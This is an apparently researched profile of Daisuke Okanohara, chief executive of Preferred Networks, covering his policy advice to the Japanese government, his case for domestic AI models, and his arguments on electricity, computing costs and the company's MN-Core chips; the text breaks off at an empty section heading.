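# Daisuke Okanohara on Japan's AI Strategy, Computing Power and Semiconductors

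## Who Okanohara is and where he has spoken on policy

Daisuke Okanohara is a Japanese computer scientist and a co-founder of Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo company that designs AI chips, trains language models and sells software and robots that use them. He became its chief executive on 26 November 2025. Since at least December 2022 he has taken part in government councils on semiconductors and AI. In lectures to ministries he has argued that Japan should keep developing AI models at home and needs better chips and research conditions to do so. He has firsthand knowledge of the technology, and PFN sells much of what he recommends.

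### Career

Okanohara was a graduate student in 2006 when he, Toru Nishikawa and others founded his first company, Preferred Infrastructure, which made search engines and other language-processing software. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Tokyo in 2010, according to the biographies in Nishikawa and Okanohara's *Co-Founders' Message*. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state body, gave him development funds three times through a scheme for young engineers, and the last of those projects led to the company's search business. He described this in *Transforming AI into an infrastructure that supports society*, an interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun dated 13 November 2026.

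In the same interview, he explained why he bet on AI when people mocked it as "artificial unintelligence". Computers had become about 1.5 times faster every year for decades, and he expected this to continue. In the English text, he expects a gain of "hundreds of millions of times" within ten or twenty years. That figure cannot be right, because growth of 1.5 times a year compounds to about 58 times in ten years and 3,300 times in twenty. The error may be the translator's, and the smaller gains are still enough for his argument.

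In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, showed how well deep learning (training neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data) could work. This led him and Nishikawa to split off the search business and found Preferred Networks (PFN) to apply the method to factories, robots and materials research. PFN's factsheet, *会社概要* (2025), gives the founding date as 26 March 2014 and the staff in October 2025 as about 350.

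Okanohara was PFN's chief research officer in March 2025, according to his colleague Kenta Oono's *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方* (2025), and its chief technology officer by July, according to Preferred Networks' *経営者略歴* (2025). Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes* announced the November change, which moved Nishikawa from chief executive to chairman, responsible for long-term strategy and outside relationships, and put Okanohara in charge of running the business. In his comment on the appointment, Okanohara promised to grow every part of the business in parallel, from chips to finished products. He also heads Matlantis, a subsidiary that sells an atomic-level materials simulator.

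He has written or co-written several Japanese books on deep learning, diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators) and foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). The book on diffusion models won the Okawa publication prize, and in fiscal 2022 he received a state honour for master craftsmen for his work as a data scientist.

### PFN's four layers

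PFN divides its business into four layers, and most terms in Japan's AI debate relate to one of them. The bottom layer is chips. An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most widely used, and PFN has developed its own series, MN-Core, since 2016. The next layer is computing infrastructure, which consists of the clusters of machines that hold the chips and the cloud service through which PFN rents them out. Computing power, or compute, means the processors and the electricity to run them.

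Models form the third layer. Training builds a model from data by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts well. PFN's first PLaMo language model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 480 GPUs for a little under a month, according to Okanohara's *未来社会での先端半導体の活用領域* (2024). PFN released the model in September 2023 for research and commercial use. It is open-weight, meaning that PFN published the trained parameters so anyone can run the model on their own machines.

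Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in tokens, often words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Okanohara's *生成AIの進化と未来* (2026), the slides for a lecture at the finance ministry's research institute, gives a price of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. His example is a question about the risks in trade between Japan and the United States six months ahead, with 16 tokens of input and 600 of output. At the highest price, that answer costs about 1.5 cents. He calls the data centre a "token factory" that turns electricity, servers, buildings and models into tokens for sale.

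The fourth layer is applications: Matlantis, a system called MiseMise that analyses camera footage of supermarket shelves, and Kachaka, a small transport robot.

Sovereign AI, a term that applies to all four, means a country's ability to develop, run and control AI without depending on foreign suppliers. In his lecture, Okanohara applied the term to data, models, computing infrastructure, operation and governance, and listed Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France among the countries pursuing it. PFN sells roughly the range of goods a country would need to cover all five areas.

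### What PFN stands to gain

Nishikawa and Okanohara have a technical reason for working on every layer. A company that builds applications and models can see which calculations its customers will need next and design chips for them, and it can design its models to suit the chips it knows are coming. This breadth makes Okanohara useful as an adviser to a ministry, because he can speak about chips, models and customers from his own work. It also gives PFN an interest in almost any advice he might give. Support for Japanese models helps PLaMo, support for Japanese chips helps MN-Core, and a budget for researchers' computing could become revenue for PFN's cloud.

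Okanohara sometimes speaks in both roles on the same slide. In February 2024 he advised the education ministry to set up teams to help researchers use large AI models, and added that PFN, for example, could do some of this work. He was then also president of Preferred Elements, a PFN subsidiary that was building a model with 100 billion parameters under GENIAC, the economy ministry's programme to provide Japanese developers with computing power and other support. Okanohara's *生成AIの進化と今後の展望* (2024), a talk given at a trade fair on 24 May that year, reproduces the project's official outline.

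PFN's ties to the state have multiplied since. The finance ministry lecture of April 2026 included six slides on PFN's work. They covered, among other things, the use of PLaMo in Gennai, the government's in-house AI service, and chip research under contract to NEDO, the public agency that funds energy and industrial technology. In October, Preferred Networks' *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project on xPU Design and Development* (2026) announced a further NEDO project with the chip designer Tenstorrent, on processors that combine electronics with photonics.

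PFN also needs private capital. Oono lists Toyota, NTT, Hitachi and the state-owned Development Bank of Japan among its shareholders in March 2025. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries signed a capital and business alliance with PFN on 31 August 2026, announced in Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). A week before that announcement, Hsiao's *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO as Japan's AI chip ambitions outgrow private funding* (2026) reported that PFN was preparing to list on the stock market because manufacturing an AI chip at volume now costs more than designing one. Anything Okanohara says in public about demand for Japanese chips therefore also reaches possible investors. That interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but his figures for PFN's products need an outside check.

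### Committees and councils

His longest documented membership is on the committee for the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The economy ministry (METI)'s *第二回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿*, the roll for the second meeting, lists him as chief research officer, and he mentioned his membership on his slides in February 2024. He was still a member, and by then PFN's president, at the ninth meeting on 5 March 2026. METI's *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026) lists fifteen members besides the chair, including lawyers, consumer advocates and people from Fujitsu and IBM Japan.

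He also holds PFN's seat on METI's Semiconductor and Digital Industry Strategy council, where the ministry consults chipmakers, telecoms companies and large users of chips. The seat seems to belong to the company more than to him personally. METI's *第７回 半導体・デジタル産業戦略検討会議 メンバー一覧* lists Okanohara as Nishikawa's stand-in at the seventh meeting, and METI's *第１３回 半導体・デジタル産業戦略検討会議 メンバー* shows Nishikawa back in the seat for the thirteenth. Okanohara has held it since the change of chief executive. METI's *第１４回半導体・デジタル産業戦略検討会議 参加者一覧* lists him for the fourteenth meeting, which was on 23 December 2025 according to METI's *第１４回半導体・デジタル産業戦略検討会議 議事次第* (2025), and METI's *第15回半導体・デジタル産業戦略検討会議 参加者一覧* lists him for the meeting of 18 March 2026.

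The minutes of the seventh meeting, METI's *第７回 半導体デジタル産業戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2022), group the remarks of 19 December 2022 by theme and omit the speakers' names, so they don't show what Okanohara said. One unnamed participant urged Rapidus, the new Japanese maker of advanced chips, to consider a stock listing to raise money. The agendas and attendance lists for the two later meetings show only that he took part.

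### The prime minister's roundtable and the talks

On his slides Okanohara describes himself as a member of a roundtable with "next-generation leaders" in AI. This is almost certainly the meeting of 9 May 2023 at which Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, received six people in their thirties and forties. Another guest was Naoaki Okazaki, a professor of language processing, and Okazaki Laboratory's *Round-Table Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2023) also calls the meeting a roundtable. Kishida announced a new AI strategy council there. One sentence in Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) records Okanohara's contribution, which was that Japan should understand the risks better and build up knowledge of how to use AI safely.

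Okanohara then gave two talks to education ministry panels in 2024. On 2 February he spoke to a panel on semiconductor research in universities, and on 14 May to one choosing priorities for information science research. His slides for the second talk are *今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発* (2024). Both talks end by listing the same measures for the state in nearly the same words, so they are better read as one set of recommendations than as two separate pieces of evidence.

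On 16 March 2026 he gave a talk titled "How the Evolution of Semiconductors Creates Intelligence" at a symposium meant to draw students into the chip industry (*Attention Job Seeking Students! Exploring the Fusion of AI and Semiconductors*, 2026). He gave the finance ministry lecture on 24 April. It is the longest and most recent full statement of his views on policy.

### The newer bodies

Japan has since created more powerful forums, but Okanohara is not a member of the main ones. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿* lists sixteen members of the expert panel under the 2025 AI law, and he is not among them. He also did not attend the panel's second meeting on 4 November 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025). The cabinet of Sanae Takaichi plans investment in seventeen fields through the Growth Strategy Council, and the Cabinet Secretariat's *日本成長戦略会議の構成員*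 does not list him as a member. The council has a working group on AI and semiconductors, but he is not one of the ten expert members listed in the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ・半導体ワーキンググループの開催について* (2026). An amendment in April 2026 changed only one member's job title.

AI executives Ren Ito of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and Yosuke Okada of ABEJA, another Japanese AI firm, sit on both the government's expert panel and its working group. Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet is also on the panel, and Atsuyoshi Koike of Rapidus is in the working group. PFN has a basic agreement with Tanaka's and Koike's companies to provide Japanese AI infrastructure, but this does not make the two men PFN's spokesmen.

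Okanohara does have an indirect route to the working group through METI's semiconductor council. *AI・半導体WG新設* (2026), a document from the education ministry (MEXT), explains that the working group relies on the council for detailed discussion of chips. At the council's March 2026 meeting, METI asked members where Japan could win in light of the growth strategy's draft roadmaps (METI, *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性について*, 2026). For AI, the working group relies instead on an industrial-structure group under the expert panel, and the published lists don't make clear whether Okanohara belongs to it. The working group's chairs can also invite outsiders to a session.

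### What kind of record this is

Most of what Okanohara has said on policy survives as slides. A typical slide has a conclusion, a few bullet points and perhaps a chart, without the reasoning he may have given aloud. In his February 2024 talk, for instance, he forecast that AI, once in full use, would add more than 2,000 terawatt-hours a year to the world's electricity consumption, but the slide gives no date or calculation. He does sometimes flag a number as uncertain. In the finance ministry lecture, he showed a 2025 estimate of where Japan's spending on AI services goes, with a note that the estimate could well be far off.

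Okanohara comes closest to a full argument in his finance ministry lecture, where he sets out four objections to building Japanese models and then gives six reasons in favour. The interviews add little, because the student newspaper asked mainly about his career and Jiji published only a sentence. PFN's press releases and factsheets are evidence of the company's position, and of his own only where he signs them or comments in his own name. There are no transcripts of the ministry talks, so a subject's absence from the slides is weak evidence that he had nothing to say about it.

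## Whether Japan should build its own AI models

Domestic AI (*kokusan AI*) is the usual Japanese term for AI models developed in Japan, rather than foreign models that Japanese companies use or adapt. In his finance ministry lecture of 24 April 2026, Okanohara said it was very important for Japan to keep developing generative AI domestically. Before giving his reasons, he asked his audience whether there was any point in doing so and made a strong case against it.

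### The case against

Anyone can pay to use the best American models, and Okanohara conceded that they are not very expensive for what they do. Companies that want to run a model themselves can download good open-weight ones. He named DeepSeek and Qwen from China and Nemotron from Nvidia. Building a leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen, and the result may be worse than a free model.

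Some of his other slides strengthen these objections. He said leading developers train their models in data centres that draw between 100 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, and that hundreds or thousands of people work on each model for several months. PFN has about 350 staff in total. He also estimated that the price of a given level of ability falls to between a hundredth and a thousandth of its previous level each year, so a task that costs 10,000 yen today could cost 10 yen in a year.

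He puts Japan about a year behind the United States. If both estimates are right, a Japanese general-purpose model will reach the market when foreign models of the same ability cost almost nothing to use. It could not earn back its cost by matching those models, so it would be worth building only if it offered something they don't.

### How far behind Japan is

Okanohara ranked American companies first and said they keep their technology mostly closed. He placed Chinese developers a few months behind and said they quickly imitate and absorb American models, then publish the results as open models. He placed Japan and the other countries he listed as pursuing sovereign AI about a year behind. He cited a comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The one-year figure describes the whole last group, not PLaMo alone.

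The order of the first two still held in December 2026. The strongest public models were American and the best open-weight ones were Chinese, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). But Chinese companies have become less dependable about releasing weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) reported that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max that month without releasing them. The best argument against Japan building its own models is that free ones are available, and that depends on what a few foreign companies decide to publish.

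Okanohara had discussed how Japan compares with China and the United States in *This Startup Just Built Japan's Most Powerful Supercomputer*, an episode of the Disrupting Japan podcast from 14 May 2018. PFN was then working on driverless cars and factory robots and had not begun to develop language models, so the discussion predates the competition in which he ranked countries in 2026.

### Six reasons to build anyway

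Okanohara gave these reasons for continuing:

- Japan should be able to go on using AI if foreign companies change the terms on which they offer their best models.
- Computers and data are not enough to produce a model at short notice, so the country has to build up experience of developing them.
- Some customers don't want to send confidential information abroad and need closed systems that keep working whatever happens internationally.
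- Users may want a model without the bias of a particular state or ideology. He noted that critics had found bias in models from other countries as well as China.
- Dependence on foreign services adds to the digital deficit, the amount by which Japan's payments abroad for digital services exceed its receipts.
- A model trained on a substantial amount of Japanese text can preserve varied Japanese expression and respect Japanese social norms.

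Most of this is common among countries that want sovereign AI. In *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Tanabe (2025) traced the movement to concerns about data and security, technical independence, domestic industry and cultural fit.

Okanohara wants Japan to have domestic options in the areas it needs to control, according to *Japan's "Japanese Language Shrinkage" Warning, Why Domestic AI Options Now Matter*, a blog post that paraphrases an argument he made around the end of 2025. He does not think that Japan must make everything itself. He expected AI to move into government, corporate and health data within five to ten years, and he worried that Japan would have less control over those systems if relations with the supplier's country worsened.

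Some of Okanohara's reasons for Japan to build its own AI models only require that a model run in Japan, which a foreign open-weight model can do. Others require that Japanese developers train the model.

### Supply and secrecy

Events tested the supply argument within two months of the lecture. Okanohara had warned that governments might use access to AI as leverage. His examples included a proposal inside the US government to make countries that buy large numbers of AI chips invest in the United States, and the dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic, during which the US government temporarily designated Anthropic's Claude models a "supply chain risk". He also pointed to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, and suggested that most future models might be withheld too.

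On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Three days later it disabled both models for all users after the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) described the order as an export control in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. It covered US allies, including Japan, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

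Okanohara's forecast about withheld models has not held up well. In November Anthropic put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general release and offered Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, to approved organisations. The company now manages dangerous abilities mainly through safeguards and different levels of access. His broader warning has held up much better. A Japanese company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a foreign government's order. The order covered two models from one supplier, so the company could have switched to another American model, but only if Washington did not restrict that one too. The order also affected policy in Tokyo. In *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, Habuka, a senior policy fellow on AI in Japan's Cabinet Office, discussed how the government's definition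 of sovereign AI shifted after the order.

An open-weight model on a server in Japan would have kept running throughout, because nobody can withdraw parameters that a user has already downloaded. It would also solve most of the secrecy problem. Okanohara's example of that problem was a paper in which Anthropic analysed its users' requests on a large scale, which a provider can do only when the requests pass through its own systems. For continuity and secrecy, then, Japan needs servers and people who can run models more than it needs its own models.

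However, foreign developers could stop publishing weights. Japanese users would then be left with the models they had already downloaded, which would age quickly, since Okanohara reckons that almost any new benchmark is close to saturated within a year. Users also can't easily find out what a foreign developer has trained into a model, which is a tolerable risk for summarising meetings but a serious one for defence.

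### Know-how

Of the arguments for building models in Japan, the one about experience is the hardest to rebut by pointing to open-weight models. Okanohara's *大規模言語モデル開発の展望と今後の課題* (2024), his slides for a language-processing conference on 15 March 2024, describes what developers have to learn. They find it hard to tell good training data from bad. Steps that they expect to help often do harm, and the effect can change when the model gets larger. One common technique is to filter text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. He wrote that this works, but that the reason is not well understood. A team learns such things by training models and can't recover them from published parameters.

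Shuji Suzuki, who leads the initial training of PFN's PLaMo, said in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that the team had only one chance to train its 100-billion-parameter model. The engineers learned from that run how much the quality and quantity of training data matter, and they designed their next model around that lesson.

For some time, Sakana AI built on other laboratories' models instead of developing its own foundation model. Its Namazu model adapts open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business, and its Fugu system combines other laboratories' models into agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* that the company has now begun work on its own foundation model, Sawara, for factories, government offices and defence. A smaller version is due in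 early 2027. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, called pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data) the one thing the company still lacked. Like PFN, Sakana stands to gain from demand for Japanese models, but its decision to build Sawara suggests that adapting other laboratories' models was not enough for the customers it wants.

The know-how argument doesn't show how much Japan should spend. A country can keep a few capable teams in practice by having them build models far smaller than the leading ones, and Okanohara has not said how many teams Japan needs or how large their models should be.

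### Does foreign AI narrow the Japanese language?

Okanohara's most unusual argument, as the blog post summarises it, is that foreign models could gradually make people's Japanese less varied. He accepts that the leading ones may write Japanese well. But Japanese can make up as little as 0.5% or even 0.1% of their training data, so he fears that their Japanese will settle on a narrow range of expressions, which people who read the text will then reuse.

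Ohtake (2025) similarly argued in *Research and development of large language models* that foreign models contain only a small proportion of Japanese data and that their spread could erode Japan's cultural uniqueness. Ohtake works at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute and PFN's partner in developing the PLaMo 3 models.

In April 2026 Okanohara put the training data of current models at tens of trillions of characters. Even a 0.1% share of Japanese would be tens of billions of characters, several times the length of the Japanese Wikipedia if Suzuki's estimate of its size is right. This helps to explain why foreign models are fluent in Japanese. But Okanohara's argument is about variety, and testing it would require comparing the range of words and constructions in text from foreign models, Japanese models and human writers.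 Neither he nor Ohtake offers such a comparison.

Domestic models may have the same problem. For the second phase of its GENIAC work, PFN used its own models to help create a training set of about 100 billion tokens in Japanese and English. Okanohara had warned in March 2024 that text generated by language models makes learning easier but adds no new knowledge. He had also said that good, openly available Japanese data was scarce. If developers fill the gap with text from earlier models, they too could narrow the language. His argument therefore supports collecting and opening up Japanese text more than it supports any particular company's model.

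### PLaMo's record

PFN started working on language models late and with public help. Suzuki said that in 2022 the company thought the field would be hard to enter because it required so much computing power, and that it committed seriously the next year after learning that GENIAC was coming. It trained its first model, PLaMo-13B, on 1.4 trillion tokens of Japanese and English using ABCI, a supercomputer linked to the economy ministry. Okanohara reported that the training used 41% of the chips' theoretical capacity, which he considered high by international standards.

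In March 2024 he planned much larger models. One, with 100 billion parameters, would handle text, images and audio and was due that autumn. PFN would also start testing the training of a trillion-parameter model that summer. It would be a mixture of experts, a design that saves computation by splitting parts of the network into sections and using only some of them for each token.

After building the 100-billion-parameter model, PFN turned to smaller ones. Suzuki explained that by April 2025 it was aiming for better Japanese than that model produced, at less than a tenth of the computing cost and electricity use. PFN had planned to use a 30-billion-parameter model together with a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters. During training, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model passed the benchmark targets, and PFN and NEDO agreed to continue with only that model. Suzuki does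 not mention the trillion-parameter model.

This was partly out of necessity, but it also followed a trend Okanohara had predicted in the March 2024 slides, in which developers use large models to produce data for strong small ones. In his 2026 lecture he cited research in which better data had the same effect as several tens of times more computing power. That gives a small developer a chance in fields where it has better data than its rivals.

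PFN reported that PLaMo 2.1-8B-VL, its model with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on a visual task, against 81.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3, which has 235 billion. The example on Okanohara's slide is finding a cardboard box with a red tag on the upper left of a shelf. That is useful in a warehouse, but the slide does not name the test, and one score is weak evidence of general ability. Okanohara also claimed performance on a par with the top foreign models on JFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions in Japanese.

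PFN's most recent claim is about translation. On 7 October 2026 it introduced a model based on the third generation of PLaMo, described in its *plamo-3-translate*. The company claims world-class quality at a few hundredths of the price of existing services. It used hundreds of times as many training tokens as for the previous version, and hundreds of times as much computation for synthetic data. PFN acknowledges that the previous version's faults included translating too freely and sometimes adding or omitting information. In PFN's example, an English email begins "I realize this adds another step for you". The new model opens with a conventional Japanese apology for the trouble, while an unnamed rival translates the sentence nearly word for word. PFN's version is more natural, but a stock apology does little to show that the model can vary its expression.

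All these results come from PFN, and none covers programming, which Okanohara says accounts for more than half of current demand for language models. PLaMo looks competitive in some tasks that involve Japanese text or favor a small model, but the evidence doesn't show that it could replace a leading American model if access were cut off again.

### The national project

The government has since decided to fund a much larger attempt. On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry selected a group including SoftBank for up to 1 trillion yen in support, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. About 390 billion yen of this is for fiscal 2026 and goes to a new company, Noetra. TechNews 科技新報's *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) also reports Noetra's selection. The fiscal 2026 money alone is within the range Okanohara gave for the cost of a leading model.

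NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists PFN as a participating company. PFN has seconded engineers to the development team alongside the core members (SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda) and a national research institute. Noetra has 44 investors, but the announcement does not specify whether PFN is one of them or how many engineers it has sent. Okanohara is not among the five executives who commented. PFN thus has an interest in both the national model and PLaMo, which will presumably draw on some of the same people.

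Noetra plans to start in fiscal 2026 with a language model for reasoning. It wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space well enough to work in the real world by fiscal 2030. Its main computing centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, is due to open in June 2028. Okanohara's rule of thumb is a million GPUs to a gigawatt, which would mean these draw less than 30 megawatts. Even if the true figure is three times as high, the site would be smaller than those he described for training leading models.

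The planners seem to accept that Japan can't lead in every area of AI. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), relaying a report by the newspaper Nikkei, attributes the focus on manufacturing to the growing difficulty of catching up with American and Chinese companies in the most advanced fields, such as cyber defence. The main alternative to matching foreign models across the board is for Japan to compete where its factories give it data and customers that others lack. Okanohara partly agrees. He told Gakusei Shinbun that PFN wants to use AI to promote Japan's strengths in manufacturing and entertainment, and to export Japanese AI products as the country once exported manufactured goods.

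However, specialisation fits poorly with his supply argument. The model that Washington cut off in June belonged to a class known for its hacking ability, so a good Japanese model for factories would not have replaced it. Cyber defence is also the field that the planners regard as hard to catch up in.

Customers may nevertheless pay for domestic technology in infrastructure and national security, as PFN's alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries shows. The two companies announced joint development in these fields in June 2026, and under the agreement of 31 August Mitsubishi Heavy is to invest 10 billion yen in PFN, subject to shareholders' approval and other procedures. Commenting on the deal, Okanohara said that AI for such uses has to respond in real time, run continuously and cope with the constraints of each site, so a better model is not enough and hardware and software must be designed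 together. A buyer of defence equipment has strong reasons to want a domestic supplier, and for many of its machines a small, reliable model may be worth more than the most capable one available. The 10 billion yen investment is still well below what Okanohara said a leading model costs.

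## Computing power, electricity and Japanese AI chips

A model trained in Japan still depends on foreign suppliers if it runs on foreign chips. Okanohara wants Japan to develop its own chips, but his main argument is about electricity.

In slides for the education ministry's semiconductor panel in February 2024, Okanohara wrote that the computation needed to train the newest models was growing faster than the speed of the top supercomputers, which was limited by heat and other physical constraints. Developers were getting round those limits by combining tens of thousands of accelerators, which moved the bottleneck to power, cooling and the network between chips. He expected electricity production to change little while the need for computation and data transfer grew exponentially, so he argued that research should aim for a large increase in the work a chip does per unit of electricity. He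 also asked for research on software that makes full use of the hardware, and on AI tools for designing chips and finding materials for them.

In his finance ministry lecture of April 2026, he applied the argument to running models. He expected supply to limit AI more than demand would, and he called tokens per unit of electricity the most important measure for a data centre. A data centre also uses electricity for memory, data movement and infrastructure, so he wanted investment in anything that improves the whole system.

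PFN engineers Nakamura and Kawata (2026) write in *The Making of AI Chips* that computing power used to grow fourfold every three years as chipmakers shrank their circuits. They put the growth in computation behind the leading AI models at about 4.6-fold every year, or 97-fold in three years. Developers have to make up the remaining factor of 24 with better designs or with more chips, which need more power.

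So far the leading developers have relied heavily on using more chips. A country with plentiful power can compete that way even if its chips are inefficient. Efficiency matters most to countries without plentiful power, and Japan imports most of its fuel.

### Training PLaMo-13B

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. PLaMo-13B, PFN's first language model, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations.

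The 480 GPUs were Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At the 41% efficiency Okanohara reported, they performed about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ operations a second together and needed about 21 days for the training. This is consistent with his statement that it took a little under a month.

Perfect software would have cut the time to eight or nine days at most. A training run 97 times as large would have taken five and a half years on the same machine.

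### What a gigawatt produces

Okanohara forecast in 2024 that AI, once in full use, would need more than 2,000 extra terawatt-hours of electricity a year, far above current projections for this decade. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). On that projection, AI would add nearly 390 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of Okanohara's figure.

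He gave no date, so the projection does not contradict him. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the projected pace, it would rise by 2,000 terawatt-hours by about 2036. The agency also expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment to limit growth, which supports his premise that power is a constraint. But it lists shortages of memory and chip packaging too, and an efficient new chip needs both.

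Okanohara credited a talk by Nvidia for his rule that a gigawatt powers a million GPUs. By the same rule, a gigawatt produces 23 trillion tokens a day and can earn $50 billion a year at $6 per million tokens. At that price, 23 trillion tokens bring in $138 million a day, or $50.4 billion a year, so the arithmetic is right. Each GPU draws one kilowatt and earns about $50,000 a year. A kilowatt-hour yields just under a million tokens, which sell for about $5.75. A data centre that can't get a larger grid connection can double its sales only by doubling the tokens it gets from each kilowatt-hour or by raising its price.

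The rule's hardware assumption is optimistic. Nakamura and Kawata put the power draw of an Nvidia rack with 72 recent GPUs at about 120 kilovolt-amperes, or up to 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. At 1.7 kilowatts each, a gigawatt can run about 600,000 GPUs, and fewer if it also has to power the cooling. The $6 price is even less certain. At $0.10, the bottom of Okanohara's price range, the same gigawatt would earn about $840 million. He warned that the numbers depend on the price and the model.

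He also thought some providers might be able to charge several times, or even several tens of times, the general price for tokens that come from a particular country or arrive faster and more reliably. That premium would help a Japanese provider whose model is a year behind, but he offered no evidence of anyone paying it.

Okanohara's 2024 forecast of 2,000 terawatt-hours a year is a steady 228 gigawatts, enough by this rule for about 5,200 trillion tokens a day. That is 37 times the 140 trillion a day that a press report he cited gave for the whole of China. The world would have to use that many tokens to reach his forecast through inference alone, and more if chips become as efficient as he hopes. He argues that efficiency lets a country produce more AI with the electricity it has, but he does not promise that the country will use less electricity.

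### Where 100 yen goes

Okanohara connects the chips to the digital deficit through an estimate of where spending on AI goes. Of every 100 yen a customer pays for a language model, 25 go to the model's provider and 75 to the cloud service that runs it. The cloud company keeps 15 of those 75 and spends 40 on AI servers, 10 on electricity, 7 on equipment such as cooling, and 3 on land and buildings. Of the 40 for servers, 28 go to the chip designer and 12 to the foundry, which makes the chips.

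He reckoned that only 20 to 30 yen of the 100 stay in Japan at present, and that much of the money leaves even if the data centre is in Japan. Adding his shares for the chip to that estimate gives these upper limits:

| Chip in the data centre | Yen that stay in Japan, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Foreign chip (Okanohara's estimate of the present) | 20–30 |
| Japanese design, made abroad | 48–58 |
| Japanese design, made in Japan | 60–70 |

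Using a Japanese model would keep up to 25 more in Japan. On these figures, designing the chip is worth more to Japan than either making it or supplying the model, because the designer of a dominant chip earns a large profit. A new Japanese designer could not charge Nvidia's prices, but this hardly weakens the point, because if PFN sold its chips for less, its Japanese customers would keep the difference.

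The shares are rough because they rest on estimates of OpenAI's costs. Okanohara said that AI chip companies have gross margins of 80 to 90%, but the shares imply only 70% (28 out of 40). His two sets of figures also conflict. If electricity takes 10% of the $50 billion that a gigawatt can earn in a year, it costs 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what large industrial users normally pay.

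The digital deficit covers only services. When a Japanese data centre imports GPUs, the payment counts as trade in goods, so replacing them with Japanese chips would improve Japan's trade balance without changing the digital deficit. The digital deficit shrinks when customers move from a foreign cloud or model to a Japanese one.

### The first two MN-Core chips

PFN developed MN-Core with Kobe University. According to Nussey and Uranaka's *Japan startup Preferred Networks designs own AI chips to beat bottleneck*, the company wanted to save energy and reduce the risk of not getting enough chips. PFN has used the first chip since 2020 and sold the second, MN-Core 2, since 2024. Preferred Networks' product page, *AI Chips*, lists a server with eight MN-Core 2 chips at 20 million yen.

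In an ordinary processor, much of the chip's area is used for circuits that select the next instruction and the data to keep close by. In an AI model, most of these choices can be worked out in advance. PFN therefore leaves them to a compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into machine instructions, and uses the space for arithmetic. All the arithmetic units run a single stream of instructions, so they don't have to wait for one another.

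MN-3, a PFN supercomputer with 160 of the first chips, topped the Green500 ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency in June 2020, June 2021 and November 2021. These results are good evidence that PFN can design efficient hardware. But the ranking tests the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, while AI mostly needs 16 bits or fewer, and the latest of these results is five years old. According to PFN's published specifications, MN-Core 2 performs at most a fifth more 16-bit operations per watt than its predecessor, and fewer 64-bit ones, although TSMC makes it with a newer process.

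The simple hardware also makes more work for programmers. Nakamura and Kawata told students in May 2026 that the compiler sometimes cannot find a valid plan for a program, and that engineers then have to repair the compiler, rewrite the program or add hints. They keep a large spreadsheet of operations that don't work yet and divide them among teams. Customers who switch from GPUs have to do some of this work themselves or rely on PFN to do it.

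### Memory and the L1000

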